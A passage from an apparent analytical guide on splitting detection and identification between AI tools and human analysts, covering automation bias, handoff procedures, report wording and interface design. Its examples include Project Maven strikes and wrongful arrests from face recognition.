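Experience with AI in general is a less dependable guide. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

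The participants were members of the public, and Horowitz and Kahn measured their experience instead of assigning it, so something else about knowledgeable people could explain the pattern. Still, it suggests that a short introductory course, such as a half-day demonstration, may turn a wary analyst into an overconfident one, so supervisors would do well to check recent trainees' work most closely.

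A single bad mistake can also outweigh a long record of correct answers. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, along with an AI's judgement of whether each image was a threat. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. The AI either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, at the start, at the end or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had already rated how severe each mistake would be.

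Trust was lowest when a severe mistake came last, averaging 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one," one participant wrote. In the military setting, trust was about 0.85 points lower after a severe mistake at the end than after no mistake. Freel and colleagues found no significant differences in the social media setting.

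The evidence on timing is weaker than it looks. When people who saw no mistakes were excluded, the separate effects of severity and timing were only just significant, and their combined effect was not significant. In the military setting, Freel and colleagues report no significant difference between a severe mistake at the end and one at the start. They measured what participants said about the AI but did not test whether participants would stop using it.

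One mistake in 14 is weak evidence about accuracy, because it is compatible with a system that is right anywhere from about 66% to almost 100% of the time. It may be better evidence of how much harm a mistake can do, and participants who lowered their trust after a severe mistake may have been thinking of what the next one could do. A team can separate accuracy from harm by recording an error rate for each function and reviewing severe mistakes separately. It should also avoid asking analysts for trust ratings just after a serious error, or at the end of a supplier's demonstration, where the supplier can arrange for the last result to be good.

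Analysts who do the identifying themselves also have to judge how sure they are. A person's probabilities are calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people can learn calibration by watching an AI. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was of a type linked to cancer. They practised with the right answers, then with the output of an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally worked alone.

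One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only labels. Only the group that saw the original probabilities became better calibrated. Its average calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. The novices were right only about 70% of the time, so near-certainty was not justified for their own judgments, even though it was for the AI's.

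They learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells deserved more doubt, since their ability to tell the two types apart improved no more than in the other groups. Just watching an identification system may likewise make analysts more cautious without teaching them which emitters are hard to identify. To learn that, they need results for each type of emitter, including their own results. The paper does not recommend secretly showing users false probabilities. A team that wanted a cautious display for training would have to label it as one and keep it away from live work.

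### How colleagues affect trust

An analyst's trust also depends on people elsewhere who build the system, supply its data or use it. Dorton calls this "supradyadic" trust because it extends beyond the dyad of one user and one machine. The 27 interactions he counted in the intelligence interviews fall into three periods.

| When | Number | What other people did |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | 17 | Took part in development or were left out (10); supplied or labelled data (7) |
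| During use | 7 | Confirmed the AI's output (4); lacked the knowledge to spot its errors (2); gave technical support (1) |
| After use | 3 | Misused the output or handled it in unclear ways (2); offered no way to report problems (1) |

Most of these influences therefore affected the analyst's trust before they first used the system. One participant trusted a system more because its developers were working with younger users. Another blamed a system's failure on developers who knew the mathematics but not what users were trying to achieve. Neither belief distinguishes between functions, so either could lead an analyst to trust the whole system to the same degree until they learn from experience how much to trust each function.

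Dorton expresses the idea as a formula in which a user's trust depends on the usual factors between user and machine (v₁ to vₘ) and on the ways other people interact with the machine (h₁ to hₙ). The formula has no weights, so it makes no predictions yet, and he offers it as a "folk theory". He also raises an objection. If colleagues feed a system bad data and it performs badly, the user may be reacting only to the performance, which older accounts of trust already include.

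#### Confirmation by another cell

One participant gained trust in the AI after another intelligence cell confirmed that a threat it had identified was in the area. In a second case, analysts at another organisation said that the AI's output must be inaccurate, but it turned out to be right. A user who had stopped at that first reply would have lost trust for no good reason.

Dorton counts only people who reached their conclusion without the AI. A confirmation gets its value from that independence. Suppose that 9% of alerts are real, and that a second cell with its own source confirms 80% of real threats and 5% of false ones. Its agreement raises the probability that an alert is real to about 60%. If the second cell is only looking at the same alert on its own screen, even firm agreement leaves the probability at 9%.

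A confirmation also supports only the function it tests. A cell that sees a ship where the system reported one has confirmed the detection. Unless the cell also knows which ship it saw, it has added almost no evidence that the system identified the ship correctly.

#### Estimates that become facts

Another participant's team took a month or longer to establish an answer that an AI could estimate sooner. By the time it finished, colleagues had adopted the AI's number, which was wrong. The team could offer only a range, which was "less satisfying to people that already latched on to the AI output", and had to ask those people to admit to their superiors that they had been mistaken.

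The participant lost trust in the AI, but much of the harm came from people passing its numerical estimate up the chain without noting that nobody had checked it. People can also drop the caveats from an identification, so that "possible frigate, AI suggestion" becomes "frigate" in a briefing. If an analyst later reports an unidentified warship, that report then seems less informed than the AI's suggestion.

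#### Missed by the AI or dismissed by a person

A third case is the user, mentioned earlier, who could not tell whether an AI had missed something or a person had disregarded its alert. Only a miss is evidence against the detector, since a colleague may disregard an alert simply because they require stronger evidence. An analyst who has to guess which happened may lose trust in a function that worked. A log of dismissed detections would let the analyst check afterward. Dorton also suggests asking in advance whether the criteria for rejecting an output are individual or known to everyone.

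#### How trust and distrust spread

Opinions about an AI can also spread directly from one teammate to another. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had each worked in a three-member team of humans and AI. They asked how people reacted when a human or AI teammate expressed trust or distrust in an AI teammate. Both spread more readily when people thought the teammate expressing them was trustworthy.

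That can help a newcomer, who has no record of their own to go on. But a trustworthy colleague may not be well informed about every function. Suppose a respected analyst finds three wrong names in one night and tells the next watch that "the system is playing up". Because the next watch is not told that the errors were in names, it may start to doubt the alerts as well. The effects of system-wide trust within one person and of distrust spreading between people would then add up, although no study has yet measured the two together.

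An analyst may also have no colleague to ask whether an AI is wrong. Two of Dorton's participants lost trust because their co-workers had come to depend on an AI and could no longer recognise its mistakes. This loss of skill matters most for junior staff.

### What a written rule on reliance should say

Pressure, false alarms, a memorable mistake or a colleague's remark can all blur an unwritten division between the functions analysts trust and those they don't, so the team needs a written rule to refer to. The rule has to specify what people may do when the system raises an alert, gives a name or reports nothing, since an instruction to "use with caution" leaves everyone to decide for themselves.

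The invented rule below is for the shipboard system tested earlier, which gave the right name 80% of the time at sea and 55% of the time near a busy port.

| Output | Open sea | Near a busy port |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Review every one. About 9 in 100 are real. | Review in order of likely harm. About 3 in 100 are real. |
| Suggested name | Use only to decide which alert to open next. | Do not use. |
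| Silence | Report as "nothing detected", never as "nothing there". Spend one hour a shift on random checks. | The same, and say that the detector misses more here. |

The rule should state where its figures come from, when someone last tested them, and the reason for each restriction. If analysts know that they must ignore names near a port because 45% of those names are wrong, they can see that the restriction does not apply to alerts.

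Any detection sent out of the office before an analyst has identified it should be labelled "unidentified" or "AI estimate, unchecked", and whoever passes it on must keep the label. A colleague's confirmation counts only if it came from a source other than the AI, and the analyst should note whether it supported the detection or the identification. Anyone who dismisses an alert should apply criteria that the whole team has seen. Anyone who complains about the system at a change of watch should say which function failed, how often and in what conditions.

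Finally, the rule should name the person who can allow an exception, because an analyst will eventually need one in the middle of the night. A supervisor can test whether the rest of the rule is clear by giving two analysts the same 20 old alerts and asking each, separately, what the rule lets them do. The rule needs rewording wherever their answers differ.

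## Passing a detection to a person for identification

A handoff is the point at which a machine's output becomes a person's task, and in a tipper arrangement it comes straight after detection. Even if a team has a rule that only people identify emitters, the system is effectively doing the job when analysts read its answer first and simply agree. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe approving the software's conclusions in quick succession.

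### The steps of a handoff

The procedure below keeps the analyst's judgement separate from the machine's for as long as possible. Each of its seven steps guards against a particular failure, but nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. The alert arrives. It should show when and where the system found the signal and leave out any name. An alert headed "possible warship" would send the analyst looking for evidence of a warship.
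2. The analyst examines the raw data, such as the recording itself and the minutes on either side of it. The system's own summary contains only what the system measured, so an analyst who relies on it is checking the machine's answer against the machine's evidence.
3. The analyst writes down a name, a rough probability and the most likely alternative. The form must also accept "unknown", or people will guess. A written answer makes it harder to believe later that one had agreed with the AI all along.
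4. The analyst consults the AI's label, if the team allows it. The team should settle this in advance, using test results for the conditions at hand. Anyone who then changes their answer should note which feature of the signal changed their mind, so that they do not give way merely because the machine disagreed.
5. The analyst seeks confirmation from a source that does not depend on the detector, such as another sensor. Sorting a queue needs no confirmation, while a strike may need several sources. The danger here is counting the same evidence twice.
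6. The analyst records what the system flagged, their own first answer, the AI's label, the final answer and any confirmation, with the name of whoever made each decision. Without this, nobody can tell afterwards which step went wrong.
7. The analyst reports the result in words that show which part came from the machine. Otherwise a reader may take a tip for an identification.

Analysts will dismiss most alerts as soon as they look at the raw data. In the listening-post example, about 200 of the 219 flagged items were of no interest, so only the remaining 19 or so need the full procedure. An analyst without time to check even those can pass them on as unidentified detections.

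The record of what the software flagged and who identified it matters most when something goes wrong, because without it an investigator cannot tell whether the machine or a person made the mistake. In February 2024, the US military carried out air strikes in Iraq, and Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. The Defense Department later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, identified as a 20-year-old student. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command later said it "did not know" about the AI's role.

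A general assurance that a human was "in the loop" does not fill that gap. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that people had taken part at six points in a decision cycle and that, with Maven, computers were replacing them at three. A log therefore has to record which decisions people still made.

### How a displayed label can mislead

An analyst who sees the AI's label before making up their mind may anchor on it, meaning they start from the label and adjust too little. In the listening-post example, the system labelled 15 of the 19 real items correctly and 4 wrongly. Suppose an analyst misidentifies 10% of items when working from the raw data alone, but when shown the label misidentifies 5% of the correctly labelled items and 40% of the wrongly labelled ones.

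| Items | Expected errors without the label | Expected errors with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rightly labelled | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 wrongly labelled | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| All 19 | 1.9 | 2.35 |

Although the label is right about 80% of the time, seeing it increases the analyst's mistakes by about a quarter. The analyst might well feel helped, since most of the labels are correct. With these error rates, a label has to be right about 86% of the time before showing it reduces mistakes. Near a busy port, where the shipboard system's labels were right only 55% of the time, an analyst who saw them would misidentify about 21% of items.

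The mistakes also become harder to catch. Of the 2.35 errors, 1.6 are on items the AI also got wrong, so comparing the analyst's answer with the AI's would probably not reveal them. The calculation leaves out the 200 false alarms, which are labeled too. If the analyst alone would mistake 1% of them for emitters of interest, and the labels raised that to 3%, the team would report four more ships that were not there.

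Consulting the label afterwards is safer, but it helps only if the analyst handles disagreements well. If the analyst's errors and the AI's are unrelated, the analyst will be wrong and the label right on about 1.5 of the 19 items, and the reverse will be true of about 3.6. The analyst's first answer is therefore correct in about 71% of these disagreements. Reopening them reduces errors only if the analyst settles more than 71% correctly, so the first answer should stand unless the analyst finds a specific reason in the raw data to change it.

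Experiments support the direction of this effect. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with an answer already on the screen. Accuracy fell in all three experiments when that answer was wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement.

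Neither result shows that a trained analyst would follow a wrong emitter label 40% of the time. If the figure were below about 29%, showing the label would help in the example above. The bird-identification experiment described earlier suggests that showing the label could help, since people did better with the AI's suggestions even though the AI was less accurate than they were. A team can measure the effect on its own analysts by giving them old signals with known answers, some with labels and some without. The test needs many signals that the system labelled wrongly. With 40 of these in each condition, the rates in the example would produce 16 errors when the labels are shown and 4 when they are hidden.

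### A worst-case label on an aircraft carrier

The false alarm off Virginia, described earlier, began when a junior sailor mistook a worst-case label for an identification. Labelling by the worst case can make sense for warnings. If a track has a 1% chance of being a hostile jet and a 99% chance of being an airliner, a ship may well want it labelled "hostile jet" so that someone looks at it. But anyone who reads that label as an identification will be wrong 99 times in 100.

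A worst-case rule also produces its most alarming labels when the data are poorest, because poor data rule out fewer possibilities. An ordinary identification system would ideally return "unknown" in that situation, so a sailor used to one could easily take a frightening label as a sign of strong evidence.

According to Dorton and Harper, the system did not show why it had classified the track as a threat, which signatures it had considered or how it had drawn up its list of possibilities. The sailor made the report while the watch supervisor was briefly away. The tactical action officer then checked the report against the ship's operating area, the distance to the supposed threat and other intelligence about its location. These checks were the right kind of independent confirmation, but they came after the report and almost too late to stop the crew going to battle stations.

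The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and the whole section, and the sailor became afraid to make decisive calls. Dorton and Harper warn that an officer in that position might hesitate over a real threat. Their evidence is one person's recollection of an event several years earlier, so the details may be unreliable. Even so, the remedy takes little effort. A display that read "cannot rule out: hostile jet" would have shown the rule along with the result, and a watch routine that included asking what else the track could be would have sent the sailor back to the evidence.

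### Face recognition as a lead

Many police forces have written rules for a similar handoff. A face recognition search compares a photograph with a database and returns the most similar faces, even if the person in the photograph isn't in the database. Orlando's policy, as quoted by the criminal justice reform group Right on Crime, tells officers to treat a result only "as an investigative lead", and never as a positive identification or probable cause for arrest. Wrongful arrests have still followed, with more than a dozen linked to the technology in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

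Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* repeats a statement from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that police obtained a warrant using only a facial recognition match and a restaurant employee's choice from a photo lineup. The arrested man lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles from the restaurant in Jacksonville Beach where someone had tried to lure a young girl. A search of licence-plate scans had not found his car near the scene. Biometric Update reported separately that the software had rated the match at 93%. Prosecutors filed no charges.

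A 93% match usually measures how similar two faces are, not the chance that the matched person is the culprit. Suppose a database holds 10 million faces, and one innocent face in a million would score that highly against a grainy photograph. The search would turn up about ten innocent people, plus the culprit if he were in the database. Even if he were, a match picked at random from the list would have only about a one in 11 chance of being right.

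Because the software chooses someone who resembles the culprit, a witness who then picks that person from a lineup does not independently confirm the match. The ACLU of Minnesota describes three arrests in Detroit in which the only evidence for the warrant was a false match and a witness's choice of the matched person from a lineup of six photographs. The ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind.

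An invented example shows how little such a lineup can add. Suppose police think there is an even chance that they have the right person, and that the witness would pick the real culprit 70% of the time. If the witness would also pick an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit 60% of the time, an identification raises the probability of guilt only from 50% to 54%. If police had found the suspect some other way, an innocent suspect might not especially resemble the culprit, and the witness might pick them only 10% of the time. An identification would then raise the probability to about 88%.

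Detroit's rules, as Biometric Update describes them, do not allow a match to be the sole basis for an arrest. Police can satisfy that wording with a tainted lineup, because it counts as a second piece of evidence even though it depends on the match. A better rule would require evidence that the match could not have influenced. Such evidence often exists. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) investigated eight wrongful arrests, and according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law*, police in all eight had skipped basic steps such as checking alibis or using DNA and fingerprints they already had.

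In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit against a detective accused of arresting the wrong man for cheque fraud based on a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The complaint alleges that the detective's department treated matches only as leads. The court has not yet decided what happened.

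Other claims are also unresolved. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports a complaint that police in North Dakota treated a match as probable cause and that a Tennessee woman spent six months in jail. The police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition. In Britain, *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) describes an arrest that went ahead despite official guidance that matches are only leads. Gould has an interest in that account as Choudhury's solicitor.

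Police rarely disclose their searches, so it is not possible to tell from these cases how often a lead becomes an arrest. There is some evidence from Detroit that narrow rules reduce the number of searches. Police there may search only when they suspect a violent crime or home invasion, and in one year they ran nine searches, one of which produced a lead.

If an analyst sends another cell a recording with the AI's suggested frigate and asks "Is this the same ship?", the suggestion can influence the answer, just as police can influence a witness by indicating the suspect in a lineup. Sending the recording alone and asking "Whose is this?" gives a more independent answer.

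### The strike near Barisha

The strike on a vehicle during the 2019 raid on al-Baghdadi's compound, near the Syrian village of Barisha, is a less clear case of a tip treated as an identification. Shabibi's account for The Intercept and Airwars goes straight from Maven's detection to the commander's call for an attack. The US military's confidential 2020 report, which NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon, describes some of what happened in between.

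According to NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), troops saw the van at 11:26 p.m. near an intersection where US forces had just engaged combatants. It turned towards the compound they were raiding, and they watched it drive 165 metres. At 11:27, an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van. The van kept moving, and the aircraft then hit it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. At that speed, the 165 metres would have taken about 25 seconds.

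The military says the men were enemy combatants who ignored warnings. In a statement to NPR, Central Command called the force "appropriate, necessary and proportionately scaled". A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which suggested weapons in the van, but the 2020 report could not establish what had exploded. Its analyst recommended a classified annex on who the men were, but Central Command later found no record of one. In 2024 the command said a second review was nearly finished and would decide whether the men were civilians, but it never released the results.

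People therefore looked at the van between the detection and the attack. If the survivor's account is true, they misidentified it on very little evidence. The troops knew that the van was heading towards them without stopping, but this did little to distinguish a fighter from a farm worker driving home along that road. Nobody has reported whether the troops knew that software had picked out the van or whether this made it seem more suspicious, so the case is weak evidence of anchoring. It is better evidence that assigning identification to people achieves little if they have half a minute and no second source.

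The review also shows how hard it is to correct an identification afterwards. A member of Airwars' staff points out in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* that the military discounted photographs partly because they lacked metadata, the embedded record of when and where someone took them. Most social media companies remove metadata automatically. The reviewers apparently never contacted the survivor.

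### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi also compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven reached a base there in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes that date from Manson's reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which come from Airwars' records of alleged US strikes.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
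|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

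Maven may have contributed to both, since finding more targets faster was one of its aims. But Shabibi names other causes. The Intercept (2020) had reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, Shabibi considers it almost impossible to isolate the software's effect.

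The software's early history is another reason for caution. According to Kraus, operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it. Manson told Hendrix that its detections flickered on and off as it assessed each video frame, and that analysts quickly stopped using it until a specialist came to help. The AI therefore probably played no part in some of the later period's strikes. Once people used it, more than half its detections were wrong, which would have made careful identification essential. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven's main platform, said the technology is critical to protecting civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm, and there is none in the Somalia figures.

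### Analysts who checked the AI's suggestions

People do not always accept a system's suggestions. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied a unit of Britain's National Crime Agency that looks for serious sexual offences committed by the same person. The unit's database holds about 37,000 cases. The AI compares a chosen offence with the others and ranks them by how likely they are to be linked to it, using five features, including the offender's behaviour and the distance between the crimes.

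Six analysts volunteered to try the tool on three real series of crimes that they did not know. Four worked on all three series and two worked on two, for a total of 16 sessions that typically lasted 75 to 120 minutes. In each session, the tool showed the 20 highest-ranked crimes. At least one was truly linked, but neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew this. The researchers took notes, tracked the analysts' eyes and recorded their clicks.

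The analysts used the ranking as a tipper and linked the crimes themselves. They could also open a behavioural matrix, a grid of what the offender did in each crime. It resembles the tables they already made by hand and does not use the AI's predictions. They opened it 279 times, and at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions. On 260 of those occasions, they compared a single crime with the original offence. On the main screen, they looked most often at each case's reference number, which they needed to find its records in other databases.

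Analysts varied in how much they checked. One opened the matrix four times in the first session and once in each of the next two, for less than 20 seconds each time. That person may have checked elsewhere, since the eye-tracker did not cover other systems. Analysts did point out that one of the tool's charts displayed incorrect data, and the researchers discarded the results for that chart.

The conditions favoured careful work because analysts had no deadline, researchers were watching them, and comparing crimes was already their profession. A list of 20 candidates also makes it obvious that most must be wrong, unlike a single match with a score of 93%. The study was about how analysts used the tool, so it does not show whether their checks led to more correct links. The matrix is only partly independent of the AI because both depend on the same database. If someone had recorded an offender's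 behaviour wrongly, both the ranking and the check could be wrong.

An intelligence team could easily borrow two features of this arrangement. It could give analysts a short list of candidates instead of a single name, and put the comparison material one click away so that checking a candidate is easier than accepting it on trust.

### Wording the report

In the last part of a handoff, the analyst reports to a reader who has seen none of the evidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203, as issued in 2015, requires US analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. A detector is part of the method, so an analyst who follows these standards should mention it and say roughly how often it is wrong.

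Ordinary phrasing makes it easy to leave out whether a person or a machine made an identification, as in "A frigate was identified north of the port." The invented examples below name the person or system that did each part of the work.

| Situation | Unclear wording | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reviewed the alert | "Warship detected north of the port" | "An automated system flagged a signal north of the port at 02:14. No analyst has reviewed it." |
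| An analyst has identified the signal from one recording | "Frigate identified by AI-enabled system" | "An automated system detected the signal. An analyst judges from the recording alone that it is very likely the frigate's radar." |
| A second source agrees | "Frigate confirmed" | "An automated system detected the signal, and an analyst identified the frigate's radar. A satellite image taken at 03:00 also shows the frigate there." |

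The directive also defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. An analyst who is right about such signals 90% of the time can therefore write "very likely". An unreviewed alert from the listening post has only about a 9% chance of being of interest, which is "very unlikely" on the same scale, but a commander could not tell that from the words "warship detected".

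Detection and identification need separate statements of probability. An analyst may be almost certain that a signal came from a ship's radar but think it only likely that the ship is the frigate. One probability for the whole sentence would make the detection look too weak or the identification too strong. The directive similarly distinguishes how likely something is from how confident the analyst is in the basis for the judgement, and it does not allow both in one sentence. A judgement of "very likely" can rest on a single poor recording, and the analyst should tell the reader when it does.

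A neutral name for an unidentified item helps only if everyone understands it the same way. During the war in Ukraine, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find potential targets and passed them to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest", with a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. On the busiest day it sent 267, or one every five and a half minutes. Kraus says the Americans chose the phrase to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia directly. The phrase sounds like a tip and does not show whether an analyst had already identified the object.

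The report should put the source of an identification in the same sentence as the name, because people who prepare briefings tend to copy the main sentence without its footnotes. "An analyst judges it very likely the frigate's radar" still includes the source and the uncertainty when someone pastes it into a slide.

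## Interface features that support a divided workflow

Software can make a good division of work hard to follow. For example, if the screen always shows the AI's label for a signal, an analyst has to cover part of the display to identify the signal independently first. Some features that could help come from incidents in Dorton and Stanley's collection, in which users praised a feature or wanted one they didn't have. Those incidents show a need, but nobody tested a design based on them. Other features come from experiments, most of which used members of the public and tasks unlike intelligence work.

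### Raw data beside the AI's marks

An analyst who sees only a detector's alerts cannot notice what it missed. When developers added AI to one group's display, they removed the raw data, and the users protested. The users had relied on small cues in the data to spot items the AI was missing. One told Dorton and Stanley that sometimes "something's there but it hasn't tripped the computer". The developers put the raw data back as a real-time check.

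For signals, the interface could show the raw data as a spectrogram, a picture of signal strength at each frequency over time, with a box around whatever the detector flagged. Analysts should be able to hide the boxes, because they draw the eye to what the system has already found. The software can also mark what triggered an alert. In another incident, users gained trust in a text-sorting model because they could see the words and phrases it looked for.

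The main drawback of showing raw data is that it takes up analysts' attention. One military system gave its users plenty of information but did not highlight what mattered, so they had to look through the parameters to work out why it had classified a track as hostile. A reasonable default is to show the raw data for the alert an analyst has open and for each item in the random checks, and to keep the rest one click away.

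### Signs that a silent detector is working

Silence from a detector of rare events is weak evidence about whether it is working. A working detector that flags something once every five days on average will still flag nothing in about 14% of ten-day periods. The users described earlier at first thought their always-on system was broken, but relaxed once they trusted its indicators. Dorton and Stanley do not describe what those indicators showed.

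The display should show how many intercepts the system processed in the past hour, which would fall if the antenna failed, and the time and result of the last test signal. A green light marked "on" would not be enough, because it could stay green with the antenna unplugged.

A detector should catch a strong test signal every time, so a single miss means something is wrong, but a detector that has lost much of its sensitivity may still pass. Faint signals can reveal that loss, but they also cause some false warnings because even a healthy detector misses a few. If a healthy detector catches 95% of faint signals and the software sends one every hour, it will miss two in a row about once every 17 days. A team could use strong signals for the hourly check and look at the results of the faint ones over a week.

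Analysts also need a way to test the system themselves, like the users who changed one input to see whether the output responded. A "test" button could send a known recording through the whole system and report whether the detector flagged it and whether the system named it correctly. An analyst who has just seen three wrong names could then find out in a minute whether the alerts are still reliable. The software must keep test items out of the live queue and reports, and it should choose the recording at random, since people in a hurry tend to pick one they know works.

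### A shared record and views for different roles

Without a record of dismissed alerts, an analyst can't tell whether the AI missed something or a colleague rejected it. The remedy is a record for each alert that everyone can open, showing the time and place of the detection, its current status and who last changed that status. Anyone who dismisses an alert picks a reason from a short list. If that takes two seconds, giving reasons for all 219 alerts in the listening-post example would take about seven minutes. Typing a ten-second explanation for each would take more than half an hour, and people would soon stop doing it.

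If the record shows that a colleague has already dismissed an alert, a second analyst may simply agree. When a team wants independent confirmation, the software should hide the first decision until the second analyst has entered their own.

People in different jobs need different amounts of detail, but their screens have to show the same facts. In one incident, military users of a single AI-enabled system had different pictures of the same situation. They had to compare their data by talking, which delayed a critical action. In another case from Dorton and Stanley, pilots bypassed the chain of command because the AI's information reached the person in charge too late for a timely order.

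Filters can cause this sort of disagreement even when every screen uses the same record. Suppose analysts see every detection with more than a 1% chance of being of interest, while the commander's map shows only those above 50%. The commander may see empty sea where the analysts see 12 detections. A line on the map reading "12 less likely detections hidden" would prevent the misunderstanding without cluttering the map.

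Users also need to know what an interface's colours mean. Some users lost trust in a mapping tool that shaded areas red, yellow and green. They believed its output was correct but realised they did not know whether red meant they should stay out or only be more alert.

All views should also express probability in the same format. In *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), online participants played film executives deciding whether to produce a film, with advice from an AI. The advice came in words ("likely") or numbers ("75%"), and for some participants the format changed between practice and the real task. In both experiments (103 and 157 people), participants whom Hood had led to feel inexpert accepted the AI's advice more often if the format had changed. The task was artificial and the participants were not analysts, but a new analyst who trains on percentages and then works with words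 may also accept a system's advice more often.

### Separate confidence for detection and identification

An analyst who sees only a single confidence figure may not be able to tell which part of an answer is weak and needs checking. Suppose one alert has a 90% chance of being a real signal of interest and, if it is, a 20% chance that the system has named it correctly. For another alert, the figures are 20% and 90%. The chance that the system is right about everything is 18% for both, but the first alert needs an analyst to work out whose signal it is, while the second needs one to check whether the signal is of interest.

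The display should therefore give two figures and word the second as a conditional: "If this is a signal of interest, 20% likely to be the frigate." It should also show the team's review threshold beside the first figure, because an analyst might dismiss an alert marked "9%" but not one marked "9%, review anything above 1%".

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply a similar idea to alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. They count a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the formula for flagging an item gives a threshold of 1 in 11, or about 9%. They ran a public dataset of labelled network traffic through two detection models and simulated how analysts would respond to three displays.

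| Simulated analyst | Missed attacks (first model / second model) | False alarms (first model / second model) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only a label and investigates at 50% | 23,693 / 27,400 | 12,959 / 12,034 |
| Sees uncorrected confidence and investigates at 70% | 32,490 / 27,509 | 9,285 / 7,681 |
| Sees corrected confidence and advice to investigate at 9% | 2,286 / 77 | 20,396 / 18,007 |

Missed attacks fell sharply with the third display, and false alarms rose by roughly half. However, the simulation assumes that each display produces a particular threshold for investigating alerts. An analyst who investigates every alert with a probability above 9%, instead of 50%, will miss fewer attacks with any display. The third display also had a safety rule that sent highly uncertain alerts, defined as those with a probability between 45% and 55%, for investigation. The rule never made a difference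 because the analyst was already investigating everything above 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners to find out how people respond, but had not run it when they published.

There is some evidence from human participants that confidence figures help. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six features in a task about planning meals for people with diabetes, with 18 participants for each feature. Everyone answered 20 questions three times: alone, with the AI's suggestion, and with the suggestion plus one feature. Showing people their own confidence beside the AI's is the only feature that both the paper's summary and its detailed results report as improving accuracy (p = 0.004). The summary also lists text explanations and charts of past performance, while the detailed results list visual explanations instead. Because participants always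 saw the added feature last, some of the improvement may have come from seeing the question again.

None of these studies gave people separate figures for detection and identification, so the case for separate figures is based on calculation. They also take work to maintain, because each figure needs its own test data and the detection figure becomes wrong whenever the share of interesting signals changes. A team that can't keep both up to date would do better to show its test record for the current conditions, such as "about 9 in 100 alerts here are real".

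### Labels that fall back to a broader class

*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) describes a system that gives a less specific answer when its confidence in a specific one is too low. A system that must always give a specific answer will often guess. Allowing it to give no answer avoids the guess but discards any broader conclusion it could have reported. In the paper's example of a brain scan, a model gives each of three malignant tumours a probability of about 33%. A system that required more confidence than that would give no answer, even though the model gives a probability of about 99% that the tumour is malignant.

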